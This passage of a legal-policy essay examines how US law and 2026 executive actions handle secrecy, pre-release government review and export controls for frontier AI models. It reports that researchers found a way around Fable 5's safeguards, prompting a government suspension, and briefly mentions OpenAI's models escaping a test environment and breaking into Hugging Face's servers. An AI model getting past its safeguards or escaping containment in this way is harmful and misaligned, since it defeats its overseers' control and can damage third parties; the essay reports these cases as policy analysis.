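The magazine appealed. In September a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, the appeals court set aside the injunction, and *The Progressive* published the article. The Supreme Court never decided whether the born secret doctrine is constitutional, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes.

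The other leading case concerned computer code. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. He sued over export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing its source code, the form of a program that people read and write.

In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeal court for the western states ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority held that his source code was speech because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to one another. The licensing rules were therefore a prior restraint, and they were unlawful because officials could refuse a licence for almost any reason, had no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal in court.

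Later that year the full court withdrew the ruling and agreed to hear the case again. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, which sent the dispute back to the trial court. A judge dismissed the case in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein.

Neither case therefore left a binding answer, but their reasoning is compatible. A court could stop one article after the government has proved a specific and terrible danger, and still forbid officials to run an open-ended licensing system. An AI researcher would have a good argument against a rule that required official approval for every paper on training methods. Her argument would be weaker if the government sued over one paper and could show a judge how it would cause many deaths.

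### Are weights speech?

Publishing a paper about a model is clearly speech, but publishing its weights may not be. A legal analysis in Lawfare argues that *Bernstein* should not protect weights, because people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work only as instructions for a machine. The *Bernstein* judges left open whether their reasoning applied to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Weights resemble object code more than source code, since nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers.

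The best reply is that researchers do learn from weights, by studying them with other software. They publish models partly so that colleagues can check their claims and find out how the models work, and a court might treat this as part of scientific communication. But the reply is harder to make when somebody posts weights so that customers can run the model, and a file is not speech merely because somebody can study it. The *Lawfare* view seems stronger for ordinary releases of commercial models.

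If courts accept that model weights are not speech, the government could restrict the release of weights more easily than the publication of the idea behind them. It would still need a law authorising the restriction, because the First Amendment only limits the government's powers. Such a ruling also would not make the weights classified.

### One model, four kinds of information

Suppose a company trains a model with its own money. It lets the Pentagon tune a copy on classified data and lets the NSA test the original. A customer then gets the original model to produce instructions for building a nuclear weapon. The law treats the information in each case differently.

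| Information | Can the government make it secret? | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the original model | Usually not | Executive Order 13526 does not reach them |
| Weights of the version tuned on classified data | Yes | Executive Order 13526 |
| The NSA's test results | Yes | Executive Order 13526 |
| The answer on nuclear weapons design | It is secret already, unless the government has declassified its contents | Atomic Energy Act |

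#### The original weights

The company owns these weights and produced them for itself, so officials may not classify them. A secrecy order could cover a training method in a patent application, but would not make the model itself classified. The Commerce Department could still restrict foreigners' access to the model under export law.

Zhang and Henderson suggest that open model weights might be born secret if the public can extract nuclear weapons information from them. If a model is closed and its developer can block dangerous answers, perhaps only those answers would be born secret.

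This distinction is practical, but the Atomic Energy Act does not clearly support it. The weights contain the same information whether or not the company filters the answers. If that information makes open weights Restricted Data, it is hard to see why closed weights would be exempt. But if closed weights are also Restricted Data, companies may already be keeping nuclear secrets on commercial servers run by staff without clearances. No court has settled the question. Zhang and Henderson sensibly want the government to publish thresholds and tell developers how to test a model for Restricted Data before releasing it.

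#### The version tuned on classified data

In March 2026, the Pentagon was discussing training AI models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Companies would train copies of their models in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance.

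The tuned weights would be easy to classify because the company would produce them for the government and the model might repeat parts of the classified data. The executive order requires people who reproduce, extract or summarise classified information to carry its markings over to the new document. The order was not written for neural networks, and it is unclear whether a model counts as summarising its training data. But the contract could settle the question by making the tuned weights government property.

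The original weights would remain the company's, since training a copy does not change them. The harder case is an engineer who discovers a better tuning technique during the project. If she used only her general knowledge, the company may want to use the technique in commercial products. If the technique reveals something about the data, or the company developed it for the Pentagon under the contract, officials may be able to classify it. Companies should settle in the contract how such techniques will be treated, because engineers will still know them after the project ends.

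#### The agency's test results

The June 2026 order that requires the classified cyber test also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The government can therefore keep its findings secret but cannot ban the model.

The NSA's results meet the ownership condition because its own staff produced them. They could fall under the category for the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. An official would still have to describe the damage that disclosure might do, and could not classify a poor result merely to spare the company or the agency embarrassment.

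The company may run its own tests and publish the results, even if they resemble the NSA's. But if the NSA gives a cleared employee its classified findings, she may not repeat them. She would then need to be able to show that anything the company published came from its own work. A company might reasonably prefer that the people who write its public safety reports never see the classified findings.

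Members of the public can ask an agency to declassify a document. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) describes the panel that makes the final decision on appeals. Under the rules ISOO set out in August 2026, a requester can appeal if the agency has not answered within a year, but the panel may then send the request back and give the agency another year. This process is far too slow for AI, because a company may replace a model several times in that period.

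Unclassified results may also become harder to get. The Pentagon has proposed a law that would let the defence secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information", meaning sensitive records that do not qualify as classified, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026). If Congress passed it, officials could withhold some test results without having to show that they met the conditions for classification.

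#### The answer about a nuclear weapon

The Atomic Energy Act applies even if an AI model worked out a nuclear weapon design from public sources, as Phillips and Morland did. Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that a court would rule the output an unlawful communication of Restricted Data.

Zhang and Henderson may be too confident about liability. A model has no intentions for a court to examine, so a prosecutor would have to show that the company had reason to believe the information would harm the United States. Zhang and Henderson argue that Judge Warren inferred this from the danger of the information itself, and that AI companies have publicly warned about nuclear risks from their models. But the editors of *The Progressive* knew what was in their article and had heard the government's objections, whereas a developer does not read each answer before the model sends it.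 A general warning that models may become dangerous is weak evidence that the company expected a particular answer, although the case would be stronger against a company that ignored a known way around its filters.

It is also uncertain who communicated the information. Export lawyers face a similar problem when a foreign user gets controlled technical data from an American model. An analysis in Just Security concludes that the company should usually count as the exporter, since it built the system and gave the user access. A court might apply that reasoning to nuclear information, or it might give more weight to the customer's deliberate efforts to defeat the safeguards.

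Some proposals would extend these old powers to AI research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites invention secrecy and the born secret doctrine as precedents for its draft restrictions on research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more cautious and lists the legal precedent for protecting algorithmic secrets as a question for further study. The caution is justified. Congress could pass a born secret law for AI, but the nuclear version has never had a full constitutional test. It also covers a much narrower field than an AI law would, because many of the ideas behind dangerous AI models are also used in harmless ones.

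### Britain

British law similarly allows the government to keep privately funded research secret. Under section 22 of the Patents Act 1977, the head of the Intellectual Property Office can restrict publication of a patent application if publication might harm national security or public safety. Ministers must reconsider the restriction within nine months of filing and at least once a year after that. Violating the restriction is punishable by up to two years in prison. Ministers may compensate an applicant for hardship, but they have more discretion over this than officials have under the American Act.

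The Official Secrets Act 1989 mainly covers people who work for the state. Civil servants and government contractors commit a crime if they disclose certain information they obtained through their positions, though usually only if the disclosure is damaging. The protected subjects include defence, intelligence and information likely to help people commit crimes. A company that trains a model with its own money can therefore publish its methods without breaking the Act. A civil servant at the AI Security Institute who leaked a reliable way to make that company's model attack computer systems could commit an offence. So could a company employee who received the finding from the institute in confidence and knowingly made a damaging disclosure of it.

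British courts also have more freedom to stop publication in advance. In the 1980s they temporarily barred newspapers from printing material from *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir. The House of Lords refused a permanent ban in 1988, largely because the book was already on sale abroad. The European Court of Human Rights later held that the right to free expression can allow bans imposed before publication, but that judges must examine them with great care.

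## Secret tests before a model is released

The US government usually cannot classify a model that a company built with its own money, and Congress has not required companies to submit their models for testing before release. Executive Order 14409 therefore uses a secret test and invites developers to submit their models for review.

### What the order provides

Under the text in the Federal Register, the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) share the main work. They had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to build the test and design the voluntary framework for reviews. They had to consult the White House cyber office, the president's science adviser and NIST, among others.

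The test is a benchmark, a set of tasks for comparing models by score. The agencies must also choose the score at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order does not define the term further, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The director of the NSA makes the final "determination" after consulting other officials. That word could refer to the choice of threshold or to the decision about each model. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to include the decision about each model, which is the more common reading. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator like NIST.

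The NSA is an obvious choice of tester in one way, since its staff know how to break into computers, but it also wants to use the models. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

A participating developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get early access so they can use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

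The order does not specify whether "access" means a copy of the weights or only the ability to send the model requests. If the government held a copy, the weights could be stolen from one more place. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive model details could attract attackers. It also expects participating companies to face closer questions about their training data and their own security tests.

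The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that. A draft that Trump declined to sign in May gave the government up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that an earlier draft would have made the review mandatory.

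The signed order states that "this section" does not authorise a mandatory licence, but this does not limit the government's other powers, including its power over exports. The order also gives companies no rights that they can enforce in court, so a developer that felt coerced would have to sue under another law.

Breaking Defense (2026) noted that the NSA must assess models whether or not their developers join the framework, and quoted Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank: "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all." If a company didn't cooperate, the NSA could presumably buy access to its model once it was on sale and test it then. In a June post quoted by PBS, the White House described its ambitions more modestly: "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models." It said such overreach would chill free speech and innovation.

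### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Officials began to influence releases before the framework existed. On 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department had restricted access to Anthropic's models, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities, and that the government had requested the limited preview. Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* collects these statements.

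The 12-day delay to GPT-5.6 was short, but it differed from the one the order describes. Under the order, the government gets a model before the trusted partners do. In this case, the partners already had the model while the public waited for the government. The order does not provide for officials to approve a general release, but they did not need that power because OpenAI agreed to their request.

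In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, the journalist Lee (2026) wrote that he had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic, but he took the news about GPT-5.6 as evidence of an industry-wide policy. OpenAI has continued to cooperate. According to CBS News, Altman said the company had submitted its later model, Astra, for review.

### The testing centre stops publishing

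Hickok wrote that within days of the June order, news emerged that the administration had asked the civilian testing centre, now called CAISSI, to stop publishing its assessments. ValueTheMarkets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* attributes the instruction to Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, and gives national security as his reason. ValueTheMarkets is a weak source for this, but CAISSI did stop publishing assessments, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

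The centre was poorly placed to resist. It hired a director in April and dismissed that person within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, a Spanish version of the Associated Press story about the centre. The centre now reports informally to a White House office, and critics fear this will let officials alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about it.

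The public had no right to the centre's reports. The Congressional Research Service notes that the centre's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either. Publishing the reports was customary but not required, so officials could stop without changing any rule.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but would not say who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies but would not "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

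Fortune (2026), citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that only a handful of companies attended the briefing on the framework. Those companies accepted the arrangement, and the administration did not plan to publish it. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview.

In September more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to release the framework, Semafor reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, both policy groups, led the effort. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to the free-market R Street Institute. The administration still had not published the framework on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including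 which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The disclosure suit

The nonprofit group Protect Democracy tried to get the framework through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records but exempts several kinds of information. On 7 August it sent requests to the White House's cyber and science offices, the Treasury, and the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, and on 1 September it sued all four. Its *Complaint* (2026) asked for fast treatment because developers release new models every few weeks or months. If an answer came after a year of litigation, the agencies would already have applied the rules it described to several generations of models.

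The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to produce the key documents. On 30 October the White House cyber office answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld all of them.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list of withheld records, which Protect Democracy had posted. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but The Information reported the same refusal. The list has three parts:

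| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cyber threat information, privileged internal advice |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the same cyber law, confidential business information |

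The list shows that the messages about trusted partners began on 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch and more than five weeks before the agencies finished the framework. The messages named partners that the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release. OpenAI had written only that it told the government who its partners were, whereas Protect Democracy alleged that officials had vetted them. The list fits the allegation better, although the earliest messages may have concerned Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the government was also allowing selected organisations to use at the time.

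Protect Democracy had also asked for records of the government's legal authority for the framework. In reply, the government listed only the draft executive order from May, which includes discussion with Justice Department lawyers. A draft order is not a statute, so the public still does not know which law, if any, the government relies on.

The national security claim is surprising because that exemption protects only properly classified information, and in August the White House official had appeared to treat the framework as unclassified. The remark may have been careless, or officials may have classified the framework later. The executive order on classification allows an agency to classify a document after someone has requested it, as long as a senior official directs or takes part in the decision.

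The government's other main ground for secrecy, the privilege for internal advice, is weak for a finished document because it protects officials who are still discussing what to do. It applies much better to the draft order from May than to a completed framework that officials have presented to companies.

A judge may read the withheld pages in private to check these claims, but judges tend to defer to agencies on national security. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November. Congress may get the framework before the court does. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that Democrats, who take control in January 2027, have complained that the administration is slow to explain itself. It also reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, has replaced Cairncross, who carried out the June order.

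### Which secrets the security argument covers

The main reason for classifying the benchmark is that a public one would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Hickok, a critic of the order, states this reason clearly. The White House says more generally that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that some tests may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The argument is sound, but people can easily stretch it to cover information that would tell an adversary very little.

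#### The test questions

The argument for secrecy is strongest for these tests. Suppose one task requires a model to break into a copy of a power company's control system through a flaw that only the NSA has found. Publishing the task would reveal the flaw and that the NSA knew about it. Publishing the full set of tasks would show which kinds of attack the agency had considered and which it had missed.

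The argument for classification is weaker for tasks built on old flaws that everyone has repaired. The agency would still have to keep these tasks from developers, but it could do that by restricting access to the file. Classifying the tasks also stops outside experts without clearances from checking them.

#### The threshold

If officials announced that a model was covered once it completed 40 of 100 secret tasks, a foreign intelligence service would learn almost nothing about American defences, because it would not have seen the tasks. A developer might aim for 39 to avoid being covered. To prevent this, officials could keep the number secret and describe the threshold in words, for instance as the ability to find and exploit an unknown flaw in a well-defended system without human help. A start-up could then predict roughly whether to expect a review.

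Hickok objects that smaller companies and academic researchers currently have no way to learn what the threshold is, how the agencies set it or whether they apply it consistently. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute thought the order was a step in the right direction but also worried about its vague criteria, PBS reported.

The framework lets a developer ask whether its model is covered. This helps a large company with lawyers in Washington more than it helps a team of ten people, who may not know whom to ask and may already have spent their money on training the model.

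Reports suggest that the framework covers only closed models, according to Fortune. If so, open-source developers do not have to worry about crossing a hidden threshold, but they may worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem "government-approved". Excluding open models would also weaken the government's security case, since a review before release is most valuable for models that nobody can recall afterwards.

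#### The procedure

The procedure includes how long a review lasts, what kind of access the government gets, who may see the model and how officials choose trusted partners. An adversary could not learn from these details which attacks the NSA can detect. Protect Democracy asked only for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the rules on access. It expressly did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold.

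Parts of the procedure may still deserve protection. If the framework describes how agencies guard the models they borrow, those passages could help a thief, and officials could black them out. It is harder to decide whether to release the names of trusted partners. An attacker who wanted an unreleased model might use the names to look for the partner with the weakest security, and the government argues that the names come from companies' confidential customer lists.

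Without published criteria for choosing partners, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are rewarding friends. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and a firm opponent of the administration, imagines officials giving the Republican Party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election while refusing the Democrats. It has no evidence that this has happened. The worry extends beyond the left. Londoño said that the government's role in choosing partners could become a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reported. Published criteria would help an excluded company prove favouritism, though they would not prevent it.

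#### The results

Some results are dangerous only until someone fixes the flaws they reveal. A general finding about a model's abilities is much less sensitive. For example, the British AI Security Institute could announce how strong Mythos was at cyber offence without revealing the test questions.

Outsiders need such findings to check the government's work. Protect Democracy contrasts the government's silence with the response to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report within about six weeks. METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI risks, published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the models' work. Researchers trying to prevent a similar escape cannot tell whether the government's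 review tests for one.

The comparison is only partly fair, because the reports explained an attack that was already over, whereas a government review may uncover weaknesses that still exist. This difference justifies delaying publication of the details, but not permanent silence about whether a model passed. It also gives little support to the decision to stop the civilian centre's reports, which came from unclassified tests.

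### Whether the scheme is a licence

The June scheme is not legally a licensing system, because a developer that refuses a review breaks no rule in the order. The Center for American Progress argues that it works as one in practice. In the Center's view, no single step created this system, but the restrictions on Anthropic made every later request a threat, and OpenAI then waited for approval. The Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

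Nobody outside the government knows what would happen to a company that refused a review, because no leading American developer is known to have turned one down since June. OpenAI may have complied out of fear, to keep a good customer, or because it thought a limited launch was sensible for a model with strong cyber abilities. Altman's complaint shows that OpenAI would have preferred an open launch, but not why it accepted a limited one.

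Companies can also still refuse in principle. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. A proper licensing law would prevent developers from staying out.

It would probably also protect developers better, because they could challenge it in court, as Daniel Bernstein did with the export rules on encryption. The staged release of GPT-5.6 had no published standards or deadline, but OpenAI had agreed to wait, so there was no refusal for a judge to review.

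## Export controls on a model and its foreign users

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order for voluntary reviews, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This applied even to Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Lutnick imposed the requirement under export law, although users never receive a copy of either model.

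### How a company can export something without sending it abroad

The Export Administration Regulations restrict exports of American goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. "Technology" in these rules means information needed to develop, produce or use another item, such as the instructions for making an advanced chip, which an engineer can export in an email.

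US law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. A company may therefore need a licence to show chip instructions to a Chinese engineer on a work visa, but not to show them to her Chinese colleague with a green card.

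Officials could try to control an AI model's weights, its answers or any use of the model. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the weights fit export control law best because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on the developer's servers, so a rule covering only them would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees.

Officials normally control an item by adding it to a public list. They can act faster by sending one company a confidential "is informed" letter that requires it to get a licence for particular exports. The letter takes effect at once, and the department does not have to invite public comment first. The bureau had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

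Two exceptions matter to researchers. The regulations do not cover most published technology and software, meaning material that the public can get and pass on without restriction. Model weights that anyone can download are therefore generally outside the rules. The regulations also exempt the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, using much the same definition as Reagan's Directive 189. This exception does not cover an Anthropic engineer's work on a confidential training method. It usually allows a professor to discuss unpublished results with a foreign doctoral student, but the professor may lose it by accepting a sponsor's limits on publication.

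In January 2025, the Biden administration added some model weights to the export control list. The rule applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and exempted weights that a developer had published. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Mondaq describes this as a policy of not enforcing it, which may be more accurate, because the announcement told officials to stop enforcement and promised a formal repeal later. Either way, Lutnick could not rely on the rule in June 2026.

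### The June directive, day by day

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, and Anthropic's filters passed risky requests about cyber security or biology to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for selected cyber defenders.

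Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. He required a licence "until further notice" and threatened civil and criminal penalties, but did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

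On Sunday 14 June, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, sent Lutnick and the national cyber director an open letter asking them to reverse the order. *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (Kelley, 2026) reported that more than 30 people from industry and academia had signed it. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reported that the number had reached nearly 150 by 16 June. The signatories included the chief executive of the security company Sophos and the head of information security at Zoom.

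This letter called the Mythos models "not uniquely good" at finding flaws. According to SC Media, its signatories also argued that the bypass only allowed ordinary defensive work, which users could already do with other models, including the open-source Chinese model Kimi. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research".

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June, and Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter the next day.

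Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5, citing two people familiar with the matter. Some NSA analysts learned on a Friday that they would lose the model. DiMolfetta (2026) published the story on Tuesday 23 June as *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, so the Friday was probably 19 June. It is unclear why the analysts learned this a week after the general shutdown. One of the two sources said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements.

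A US official told The Economist's defence editor that the cut-off included the NSA's red teams. The teams had been allowed to use Mythos through Project Glasswing. It is unclear when they regained access.

Legion, a small American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. Legion called the harm from the curbs "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

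Lutnick partly relented on 26 June in a second letter, which allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. It also exempted foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic from the licence requirement for that model. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, had taken part in the talks, while Dario Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz (2026) for *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

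On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, the department dropped the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the flaw gave users something close to a working cyber weapon, and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. InfoQ (2026) reported that he also said the administration wanted the flaw fixed and the model available again "as soon as possible".

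Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, already known weaknesses, which other public models could also find. The company said that the government had given it only spoken evidence, and that no model on the market could resist every such bypass. It argued that if officials applied this standard to everyone, no developer could release a new frontier model.

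Both accounts could be partly true, because the flaw could be minor and Anthropic could still have refused to withdraw the model. Anthropic did not address the alleged refusal in its statement of 12 June or in its longer account on 30 June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official similarly told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. But that official was on the government's side of the dispute.

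Further evidence about how serious the flaw was mostly favours Anthropic. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed that the model had once produced code showing how to exploit a weakness, a fact the company had not mentioned on 12 June. Anthropic then tested eight other models, and all eight could produce the same demonstration, including its small and much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the security experts who signed the open letter also thought other models could do the same work.

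Anthropic then trained a filter that, by the company's own figures, stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming requests. With the filter, Anthropic could deal with the problem in less than three weeks, so a request to fix it seems reasonable. The quick fix does not show that leaving Fable 5 online in the meantime was dangerous.

Officials may have had other reasons. One report, based on a single source, suggested they also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. According to Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. People have also suspected that the order was punishment for the dispute over military use of Claude, which began in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The limited launch of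 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 two weeks later makes this explanation less likely, and it made the journalist Lee less suspicious.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal powers. The 2018 Act allows the department to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The regulations allow it to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

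Mondaq considers the worry about foreign intelligence services reasonable, given the models' reported abilities, but knows of no precedent for using that power against every foreigner. Legion's Canadian programmers illustrate the problem, because Lutnick did not explain how they could help a hostile military.

The government must also show that using a model over the internet is an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The House would have had little reason to pass it if the department already had this power.

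The government's best reply is probably that a foreign user who distils a model gets much of what the weights would provide. The Harvard essay rejects this argument by comparing models with ordinary programs, where engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed export rule still does not cover object code. This comparison may understate the danger, since the NSA and FBI have warned about industrial-scale distillation. Still, the government would be asking a court to give "release" a new meaning.

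Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, under which a model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it helped somebody build tools for a cyberattack. The user receives the answer, so it is clear what the company released. But Lutnick restricted all use of both models, including for harmless tasks such as writing a wedding speech, and did not say which controlled items their answers might help people make. He could justify such a broad ban only by showing that Anthropic's filters did not work well enough, which was the main point in dispute.

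The Harvard essay also treats the exception for published material as a plausible defence. The exception does not fit neatly, because Anthropic had sold access to Fable 5 without letting anyone download it. But this also complicates the government's case, because it is hard to see what Anthropic exported if users do not receive the model, and if everyone who uses it does receive it, Anthropic had arguably published it.

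No judge has settled these questions. Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers but dropped the case after he lifted the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). Future challengers will also struggle to get a ruling, because the 2018 Act exempts export decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. They will generally have to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

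### The terms of return

Lutnick lifted the controls in a letter seen by Reuters. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to keep its commitments.

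Anthropic published a longer list of promises. It will give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with the government's testers and provide computing power for joint research. It will also show officials its reports on misuse before publishing them, though it did not mention any right to object. Anthropic described the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so outsiders cannot tell which promises Lutnick required.

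The promises about future models matter most. The June executive order lets any developer decline a government review. Anthropic may still formally have that right, but the department could now treat a refusal as a broken commitment and restrict its models again.

Neither the government nor Amazon is known to have published the report on the bypass, and the protocols for future models also remain private. According to Anthropic, the only public source for this claim, the government's civilian testers agreed that Fable 5's old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Another developer could not tell from that word which flaw would lead to a similar order.

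### Fast and blunt

The government stopped a widely used model three days after its release, without a new law, a hearing or a published reason. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Acting quickly would be valuable if a bypass let thousands of people attack hospitals. Withholding the reason for a few days can also be sensible, because attackers might learn from a detailed explanation how to use the flaw. The case for secrecy became much weaker once Anthropic had blocked the technique.

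The department also did not have to say what standard it was applying. According to Hoefer, officials could restrict a model only if it gives an adversary abilities that are not available elsewhere, or they could restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence works only under the narrower standard. A serious argument for the broader one is that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, and officials who wait for proof may be too late. But the broader standard could cover nearly every frontier model, so developers need to know which one applies.

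Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon and Microsoft, have begun to draft a common scale for judging a bypass. They propose to rate it by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. The department could use a similar scale to decide when a letter is justified. Mondaq suggests that the department could also publish technical criteria for the models that concern it and place those models in a holding category on the control list.

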